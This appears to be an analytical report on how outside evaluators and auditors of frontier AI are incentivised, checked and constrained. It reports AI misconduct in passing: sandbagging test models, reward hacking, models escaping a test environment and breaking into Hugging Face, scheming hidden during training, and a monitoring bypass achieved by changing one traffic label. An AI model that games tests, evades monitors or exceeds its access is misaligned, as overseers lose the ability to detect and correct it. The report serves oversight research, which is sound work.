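Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate of e. If an evaluator finds seven of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, and an evaluator whose true e was 0.5 would find seven or more about 17% of the time. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 79%, which is clearly above the 5/9 that the principal in the running example needs. But planting 100 flaws in one model would be a lot of work, and the flaws might interfere with one another.

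The estimate also applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Suppose half of all serious flaws resemble them, and the evaluator catches 70% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its overall e is 0.45, so the chance of a flaw after a null report is about 12%. A principal that took 0.7 to be the evaluator's e would calculate 7% and wrongly approve. People can plant only flaws they have already thought of, which are probably the ones evaluators find most easily.

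UK AISI has tried something similar with its own staff. One team trained five models; some deliberately underperformed in tests (sandbagging), and the others were decoys. Both kinds could also have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A second team tried to work out which models were sandbagging. Without decoys, an evaluator would know that every model had a planted flaw, so it could keep looking until it found one and call any odd behaviour a flaw.

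Planted flaws can also improve incentives, because the principal knows they are there but almost never knows whether a system has real ones. In the running example, for the evaluator to search with e = 5/9, a real flaw has to be worth about $278,000 more to it than a null report. If every system instead contains one planted flaw, a reward of about $55,600 for finding it is enough. The average payment is $30,900 either way, but with planted flaws the evaluator is paid in more than half of its engagements instead of one in nine, which would be much easier for a small organisation to manage.

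Planting flaws to check an evaluator's search works only if the evaluator can't tell planted flaws from real ones and the same search finds both. An evaluator that recognised the planted flaw would collect the reward for finding it and stop searching. Usually only the developer can retrain an unreleased model, so it would have to help plant the flaws, and it could choose ones that are very easy or very hard to find. An easier option is to add a few transcripts with known cheating to those the evaluator has to read. This would test only the evaluator's reading, but the developer wouldn't have to change the model.

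### Comparing what two evaluators found

When two evaluators search the same system, the overlap in their findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second evaluator found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws. If its 15 flaws are half the total, there would be about 30. Together they found 25 different flaws, which leaves about five that neither found.

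In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, which here is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Dividing each evaluator's count by this total gives an estimate of their e, which is 20/30 for the first and 15/30 for the second.

The formula assumes that each evaluator is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other has found it. This is rarely true. If both use the same methods, they will find and miss the same flaws. Suppose the system has 60 flaws, 30 of which neither evaluator's methods can detect. The estimate would still be 30, but 35 flaws would remain unseen instead of five.

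Evaluators who use different methods may still miss the same flaws. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Some flaws in AI systems are presumably hard for every evaluator to find.

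Shared misses also limit what a principal can gain by hiring more evaluators. If two evaluators each miss 20% of flaws, they will both miss the same 4% of flaws if their misses are independent, and the same 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's measure, ten evaluators with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them provides more than two independent ones would.

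Dividing the work, by contrast, raises the estimate. If one evaluator mostly examines biology and the other mostly examines cyber security, they may find only two of the same flaws, and the formula then gives a total of 150 flaws. Evaluators could also make themselves look thorough by sharing their lists. If each reported all 25 flaws, the overlap would be complete and the estimate of unseen flaws would drop to zero. The principal should therefore assign both evaluators the same area and collect their reports before they talk to each other.

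If two evaluators both report no serious flaws, there is no overlap to measure, so this method can't help when the principal most needs it. At best, the principal could compare the minor flaws that the two evaluators list and assume that they are about as good at finding serious flaws as minor ones.

### When later reviewers change the report

Several reviewers often check an evaluator's first conclusion before anyone acts on it. Their review can improve the conclusion but also make it harder to tell whether the first evaluator worked carefully. In the preliminary draft *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) analyses when an organisation can still reward the first evaluator for careful work.

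In Ye's simplest model, an analyst reaches a yes-or-no conclusion and reviewers then keep it or overturn it. S is the chance that they keep a correct conclusion, and R is the chance that they overturn a wrong one. Suppose a careful analyst is right 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, with S = 0.95 and R = 0.9. The final report is then correct 94.5% of the time after careful work and 93% after careless work, so an organisation that rewarded correct final reports would reward the two analysts almost equally.

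It could instead reward the analyst when the final report agrees with the first one. Good reviewers usually overturn mistakes, so a conclusion they uphold was probably right. With the same numbers, the two reports agree 86.5% of the time after careful work and 61% after careless work.

The reverse is true if reviewers copy the first report. The final report then always agrees with the first, so agreement gives no information, and whether the final report is correct depends entirely on the analyst. The table shows the smallest bonus that would make careful work worthwhile if it costs the analyst $10,000 more.

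| What reviewers do | S | R | Bonus for a correct final report | Bonus for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first report | 1 | 0 | $33,300 | No bonus works |
| Repair half of mistakes | 0.95 | 0.5 | $74,100 | $74,100 |
| Repair most mistakes | 0.95 | 0.9 | $667,000 | $39,200 |

When both kinds of bonus can work, rewarding agreement costs less if R is above one half. If the organisation keeps the first report and later learns the truth, it can do better than either bonus by comparing the report with the truth. A bonus of $33,300 is then enough, regardless of how good the reviewers are. This is a strong reason to archive an evaluator's first draft before the developer or anyone else comments on it.

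For AI evaluation, a mistaken report is usually a null report on a flawed system, so R is roughly the chance that a reviewer finds a flaw the evaluator missed. A reviewer who only reads the report has almost no chance of finding one, so a principal would gain nothing by rewarding agreement after such a review. Agreement becomes a useful sign of effort only if reviewers have their own access to the model, or at least to the transcripts.

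Ye also assumes that analysts report whatever their investigation produces. A real evaluator paid a bonus for agreeing with reviewers could instead write what it expects them to think. If the reviewers tend to be optimistic about a developer, the evaluator would have a reason to be optimistic too.

### Choosing which reports to check

A principal who can check only a few claims will be tempted to choose the most striking ones, such as a report that a model can help build a weapon. But if evaluators know this, they may make fewer striking claims.

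In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a different setting, language models' explanations of their own answers. A model scores each part of its input from 0 to 1 for its influence on the answer. A checker then changes some of those parts a few times each and measures how often the answer changes. The model loses points for the squared difference between its score and that frequency.

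Suppose one part of the input changes the answer half the time, and the checker tries three changes. Three trials can't come out at exactly half, so even a model that correctly reports 0.5 loses about 0.08 points on average. If the checker divides its effort in proportion to the model's scores, the model can avoid this loss by reporting 0, because the checker then won't test that part. Giving the model bonus points for each reported part that gets checked would instead let it gain by reporting influence for parts that had none.

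The checker can solve this by choosing at least some checks independently of what the model reports. If all checks are independent, reporting honestly is the model's best choice. Zhang and colleagues also propose a compromise in which the checker reserves a minimum share of checks for every part and directs the rest at parts with high scores. For this compromise, they show the weaker result that honesty beats reporting zero for everything. When they explained the payoffs to five commercial language models, the models almost always switched between hiding and reporting honestly as the rule changed.

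Human evaluators may not follow incentives as closely, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a back-check costs an evaluator $5,000 in staff time even when the evaluator has done nothing wrong. If the principal checks every finding but no null reports, the evaluator will leave out a minor finding that is worth less than $5,000 to it. If the principal also checks 20% of null reports and would discover the omission from the logs, a $20,000 penalty is enough to make omitting the finding cost as much, on average, as reporting it.

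A principal should still check serious findings closely, since somebody will have to act on them. But it should also reserve a share of its checks for null reports, especially because the developer has no reason to dispute them.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

All these checks need evidence, and much of it is secret. Canada's ISED advises evaluators to share enough for others to repeat their work where feasible, but this often isn't feasible when the model is unreleased or the test questions are private.

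Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers and evaluators both have secrets. Developers want to protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because they are expensive to produce and dangerous to lose. Evaluators want to protect their test questions, since a developer that sees them might train on them, even by accident. Questions about weapons or cyber attacks could also be dangerous in themselves. Evaluators may also want to hide their scoring methods, so that developers don't build models to satisfy the score.

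In August 2026, Google DeepMind and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that takes no cash from frontier AI companies, announced a test designed to protect both sides' secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which AVERI ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered hazards such as weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

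The test took place inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side is supposed to check the fingerprint, upload its material in encrypted form and approve the code before anything runs. A side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave then runs the test, sends the results to the recipients both sides agreed on, and shuts down.

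AVERI couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for exchanging and approving code, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google couldn't see the model's answers either. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, and neither AVERI nor Google published a safety score.

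| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| AVERI's conclusions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description of the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the full design in three ways. Google couldn't rebuild the model from open-source parts in the time available, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild it to confirm that it matches what ran. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint.

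An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this pilot, the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the developer, so this condition matters more than it would with a neutral host. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and it had little to gain from cheating on an unpublished test of a small model. But a regulator using the method to decide on a release should probably insist on a different host.

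Even a perfect enclave would reveal little about the evaluator's effort. Trask and colleagues don't state how many prompts AVERI used or how long its staff spent grading the answers. They also don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap versions between a test and release. A numbered identifier for each version would help if somebody could verify it.

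Hiding the prompts from the developer also makes the developer's logs less useful for exposing an evaluator that claims to have run prompts it never ran. The enclave could in principle replace this check by signing a count of the prompts and a fingerprint of the whole set. A back-checker with permission to see the prompts could later confirm that they were the ones AVERI used.

A signed record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses in which 82 readings may have covered only part of a page, mostly because the software stopped at a size limit. Each fingerprint was correct, but only for the part that was read. They recommend that every important record show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. An enclave's record of a safety test would need to show the same things.

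Trask and colleagues cite a figure from the chip maker NVIDIA that the technology adds less than 5% to computing costs. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code. Both would presumably take less effort with repetition, which would make it easier for a second evaluator to run its own hidden prompts on the same model.

### AI systems as auditors

If an AI system could repeat an evaluator's work for a few hundred dollars, the principal could back-check every engagement (q = 1). With d = 0.5, a penalty of $100,000 would then be enough to deter an evaluator from saving $50,000, and a penalty of that size is far more realistic than one of $1 million. An AI auditor might also ease the confidentiality problem. The forum post *Auditor in a box* proposes running an open-source language model inside a secure enclave, where it could repeatedly check a developer's internal practices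 and keep the underlying data secret.

Repeating an AI audit helps less if every repeat misses the same flaws. Suppose all copies of an AI auditor miss the same 10% of flaws, and each copy independently misses 20% of the rest. One copy misses 28% of flaws and two copies together miss 13.6%, but adding more copies can never bring the figure below 10%. One copy plus a human who misses 20% of all flaws, independently of the AI, would miss only 5.6%. Using different models helps less than their number suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

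AI auditors' results can also depend heavily on how the auditors are set up. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and tries to get a target model to misbehave. Other models then score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, normally with 20 runs for each combination.

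Some auditors got a real codebase for inspiration, because earlier research had found that this makes the scenarios more realistic. With Grok as the auditor, the codebase lowered the average scores for reward hacking (here, using improper workarounds on impossible coding tasks) from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the scores were near the minimum even without the codebase, so they couldn't fall much.

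Giving other auditors transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the reward-hacking scores for all four pairs of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase seems to have come from the benchmark's short abstract, since auditors that got only the abstract did nearly as well. They may have learned from the abstract what kind of scenario to build. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed reward hacking differently.

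Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours tested, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad idea. The three models that scored the behaviour agreed only moderately. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to carry out some of the audits of harmful instructions because its safeguards flagged them as a possible cyber risk. The findings come from one tool and a few models, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, but the shifts in reward hacking are large enough to matter.

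Small differences in set-up make AI back-checks hard to interpret. If an evaluator reports an average score of 1.3 and a back-check gives 4.8, the evaluator may still have done everything it claimed, but with a slightly different set-up from the back-checker's. A principal that penalised such gaps would punish honest evaluators, but excusing them would remove much of the deterrent. The back-checker should therefore first use the evaluator's exact prompts, models and supporting material to test whether the reported result is genuine. It can then vary them to see how much the result depends on those choices.

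An evaluator that preferred a low score could also get one without doing anything obviously wrong. It could give its auditor a codebase, truthfully explain that this makes tests more realistic, and report the result. The realistic test may even better show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, but the auditor with the abstract is better at showing that the model can misbehave at all. The principal could limit this freedom by fixing several set-ups before the evaluation begins and requiring the evaluator to report the results from each.

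## What current and proposed AI audit arrangements reward

A principal can insist on recorded searches or back-checks only if a contract or law gives it the right to, and until recently few contracts or laws did. In September 2026, after several developers' models had broken into other companies' systems during testing, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Legislators and researchers have also proposed rules, and each of these arrangements changes what an evaluator gains by searching thoroughly.

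The most detailed proposals come from two papers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access comparable to that of staff who do similar work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, graded by four levels of assurance. Arrangements with political backing include a one-page voluntary accord that President Trump presented to AI companies in late September, two new California laws and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (CNBC, 2026).

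The table compares who selects and pays the evaluator, what the evaluator stands to lose from an adverse report, which format it must use, whether it must record its search, and who checks its work. For the accord, the laws and the bill, the entries cover only the central duty, and a dash means that this duty doesn't determine the answer.

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | Cost of an adverse report | Format | Record of the search | Who checks the work |
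|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Anthropic hosts, METR takes no pay | Possibly future access | Findings, later part of the Frontier Risk Report | Staff, time and scope published | Anthropic, for the flaws reported |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | OpenAI hosts, METR takes no pay | Possibly future access | Detailed report with redactions | Methods and limits on access published | OpenAI, for the facts about its systems |
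| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic selects and pays | Possibly fees and other business | No settled standard | No settled standard | No settled standard |
| OpenAI's pilot, November 2026 | OpenAI selects, METR takes no pay | Possibly the next phase | Public reports | Apollo has to set out methods and limits | OpenAI attests to what its staff say |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Developer hosts, no pay that depends on results | Less, through legal protection and set terms | Detailed report at least every quarter | Yes, with evidence and limits | Colleagues who aren't embedded, for long engagements |
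| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Standard terms to stop shopping for lenient auditors | Depends on who pays | Standard report with an assurance level | Yes, a traceable process | An "auditor of auditors" |
| White House accord | Company partners with an outsider | – | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State framework for verifiers, state register of auditors | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer retains an auditor every year | – | Audit of compliance | – | – |
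| EU code of practice | Developer ensures that qualified outsiders test its models | – | Model evaluations | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Government would license verifiers | – | Test against safety criteria | – | – |

The arrangements are weakest in the last column. Developers have good reason to check a finding that makes them look bad, but only Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to check evaluators, including those who found nothing.

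Even an evaluator that takes no fees can have reasons to avoid an adverse report. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. A harsh report could therefore strain those relationships as well as lead to a loss of access. Accenture has more conventional commercial interests, since Anthropic pays it for evaluation work and another part of Anthropic has a business relationship with it to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict. Anthropic acknowledges that the funding of evaluations is unsettled, and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

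### What embedded evaluators can find

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding agent. An agent could avoid the monitoring by changing a single setting, which gave its traffic a different label. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester outside the company could have worked for months without finding it. This kind of access raises the maximum e an evaluator can reach, whatever its incentives.

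Evaluators who see a model during training can also catch behaviour that later disappears from view. Charnock and colleagues cite research on how often OpenAI's o3 model voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated, which rose from 2% of the time at the start of one stage of training to over 20% later. A model may also scheme openly halfway through training and then learn to make its reasoning look innocuous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the stronger claim that tests of finished models could not have caught recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier.

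The best-known of those incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate on site, and METR took no payment for the work. The investigators had planned for two days but got six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits to clear up questions about their drafts.

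Six days was still very little time. The three investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. These limits matter most when the investigators say they did not see something. They published the limits with their findings, so readers at least know which conclusions to discount.

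The developer also decided when each of these reviews took place. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. The Hugging Face review is an exception, since everybody already knew something had gone wrong, but in other cases this kind of selection could weaken the search. Suppose a developer invites evaluators into the half of its projects where the chance of a serious flaw is 10%, and keeps them out of the half where it is 30%. Three quarters of the flaws are then in projects that nobody examines. By the effort formula, an evaluator that would choose e = 0.6 for an average project also chooses only 0.3 for the ones it sees, because it expects to find less.

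Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be present continuously, as US nuclear inspectors are at power plants. Where that isn't possible yet, they would accept regular reviews, with extra ones after incidents or major changes. Continuous presence stops the developer from choosing when it is evaluated and lets evaluators follow up anything odd. But it also keeps the same evaluators at the same developer, and Jin and Lee found that Florida inspectors returning to a restaurant reported fewer violations than inspectors new to it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, or having the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer review the findings. Both seem worthwhile, though with rotation each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

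### Who decides what the public reads

METR's publication terms have varied a good deal. When it reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, one of OpenAI's open models, OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft. METR (2025) says the removal didn't change its conclusions, but it left readers with slightly less evidence of how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice to set clear criteria for its safety thresholds.

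OpenAI also had a right of approval over the GPT-5.6 Sol report. The four companies involved in the Frontier Risk Report let METR publish it without requiring their approval, although the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. Under the stricter terms of the Hugging Face review, Charnock and colleagues report, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review's scope and terms.

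Some proposals would sharply limit what developers can redact from an evaluator's report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a developer should be able to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that merely looks bad. Charnock and colleagues favour similar limits. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

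Even a fair redaction rule weakens a finding more than it weakens a null report, because it removes evidence that readers could have checked. Redaction can therefore shrink the gap between b and a, and so reduce the evaluator's reason to search, even if no developer uses it to hide bad news. This is a reason to let a trusted third party, such as a regulator, see the unredacted report.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the review had taken place. They think the clause could persuade reluctant developers to take part, but they recommend guarantees that developers can't block findings. The effort formula supports that recommendation. Suppose a published finding is worth 0.4 more to the evaluator than a null report, while a finding that only the developer sees is worth 0.1 more.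 If publication is certain, the evaluator chooses e = 0.8. If the evaluator expects the developer to block half of its findings, the average gap drops to 0.25 and e to 0.5. That expectation alone raises the chance of a flaw after a null report from about 5% to 11%, even if no developer has used the clause.

How a company responds to findings also matters, because an evaluator with a mission cares whether anyone acts on them. METR's pilot at Anthropic seems to have had no formal route for raising a flaw that the company declined to fix, although Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be responsible for the response, and that unresolved problems go to the board and, in the worst cases, to a government body. They also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt.

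### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from its staff, and in October 2026 OpenAI was in a dispute over what staff may tell them. OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

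Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed the two men's account. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee might break a rule on sensitive information while helping an evaluator. If the remaining staff think that talking to evaluators could get them fired, they will say less and the search will be worse, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

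Suppose an evaluator's own testing would find half of all serious flaws, and that for 30% of flaws, independently of that testing, some employee knows about the problem and would mention it. The evaluator's chance of learning about a given flaw is then e = 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, and the chance of a flaw after a null report is about 8%. If fear of speaking up cuts the 30% to 10%, e falls to 0.55 and the chance of a flaw after a null report rises to just over 10%. The principal in the running example should then stop approving, even though the evaluator has worked just as hard and its report would look the same.

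Charnock and colleagues list informal conversations among the risks to a developer's secrets, because staff may tell an evaluator about concerns they haven't raised with management. For the principal, those are some of the most valuable conversations an evaluator could have. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that contracts protect evaluators who test within the agreed scope and preserve any whistleblowing rights. A clear written rule on what employees may tell evaluators would help as well, so that honest staff know what they can safely say.

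### The contracts OpenAI signed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and publication, among other things.

Apollo's terms are the clearest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

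- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

This format suits a principal who wants answers to definite questions. Apollo had argued for it in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. But the first three claims are that something did not happen. One well-documented counterexample could refute any of them, while a report that supports them is a null report, and its value depends on how thoroughly Apollo was able to search.

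OpenAI controls much of what Apollo can see. It may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not solely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

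One advantage of a list of approved staff, after the dismissals, is that the people on it know they may speak. But it is a much worse way to reach employees with awkward information who were left off, whether by oversight or on purpose. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but that would probably do little to reassure an employee who wants to raise a problem quietly.

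Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is valuable because it helps readers estimate how much unfavourable information was withheld. Suppose staff make 100 statements that Apollo would like to publish, of which 20 are unfavourable. OpenAI declines to attest to any of the 20 unfavourable ones, and also to 20 of the favourable ones because they contain real secrets. If Apollo couldn't report refusals, readers would see 60 favourable statements and nothing else. Because Apollo can report them, readers also know that OpenAI refused 40, and a reader who understood OpenAI's habits would infer that about half of those were unfavourable. The inference is rough because outsiders can't tell how many refusals have an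 innocent explanation.

Apollo will publish two reports, covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not to hide findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its case. A report that found no problems would be more informative than most such reports, because readers should be able to see where the search stopped.

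The other three contracts reward different kinds of work. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits, so it can follow a surprising lead. But the limits are tight, and OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

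Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer's own tests can miss problems. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking model at Anthropic that was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment.

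Goodfire's work looks the least like an audit. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use what it learns to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still find important flaws, since OpenAI wants working models and has good reason to value a private warning. But the public should not treat Goodfire's silence as a report that it found nothing.

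Because the four assessors have mostly different tasks, OpenAI gets broader coverage, but nobody can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws they all missed. Asking two of them to search the same training run separately would make that estimate possible but would leave something else unexamined.

Critics say the pilot falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.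 Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that the pilot breaks the promise, since no employee works under these terms. The pilot could still be useful, and Mowshowitz is glad it is happening even though he agrees that it breaks the promise. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, reportedly said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the report is accurate, Apollo is already using its right to describe the limits on its work, before it has any findings to defend.

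### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers of these reports quickly tell a brief outside test from a deep inspection. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

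Under the AAL proposal, every frontier system would get at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading developers would reach AAL-2 soon. A board or an insurer could use the levels to decide how much assurance to pay for. A developer could no longer present a week of remote testing as a full inspection.

In outline, the levels describe how much the auditor can see and how little it has to take on trust, but they don't directly measure how hard it looks. Suppose an auditor could find half of all serious flaws with AAL-1 access and 90% with AAL-2 access. A careful auditor that catches 80% of the flaws it could find has e = 0.4 at AAL-1 and 0.72 at AAL-2, so the chance of a serious flaw after a null report is 13% at AAL-1 and 6.5% at AAL-2. A careless auditor that catches 40% of them has e = 0.36 even at AAL-2, and the chance is about 14%. A principal who looked only at the level would prefer the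 careless AAL-2 audit to the careful AAL-1 audit, even though the careful audit is slightly better evidence.

Brundage and colleagues try to address auditors' effort in other parts of their proposal. Auditors would follow a standard, traceable process but could change methods and scope as problems came up. They would report their scope, reasoning and conclusions in a standard structure. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms, could withdraw accreditation for poor work. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. These could make a careless null report risky, as back-checks do, if the assessors can see the auditor's logs and evidence.

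Another useful proposal is that audit conclusions should expire. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse once an important assumption no longer held, for instance because the developer had changed the model. The developer then couldn't use one clean report to cover a year of updates. Auditors paid per engagement would probably welcome the repeat business, which is another reason to settle who pays them.

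Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI helped write the paper, and all of them could gain work and influence from a larger audit industry. For that reason, somebody else should probably decide how much auditing to require. Their arguments may still be right, and few other people know the work as well.

### The accord, the laws and the bill

The White House accord requires the least of companies. It encourages its signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA, to each "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company that hired a friendly firm for a brief review could say it had done so. CNBC reports that funding, access and reporting for embedded evaluators all remain unsettled. The accord may still have had some effect, because OpenAI presented its November contracts partly as a way of meeting its commitments under it.

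A legal duty to undergo outside evaluation would give evaluators more bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and he wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it should be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. An evaluator that can't refuse poor terms without losing access will usually accept them. If the law barred release until an evaluation was complete, failing to agree on terms would also hurt the developer.

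NPR reported that no such laws exist, though Illinois has a partial version. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, Charnock and colleagues report. Developers must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

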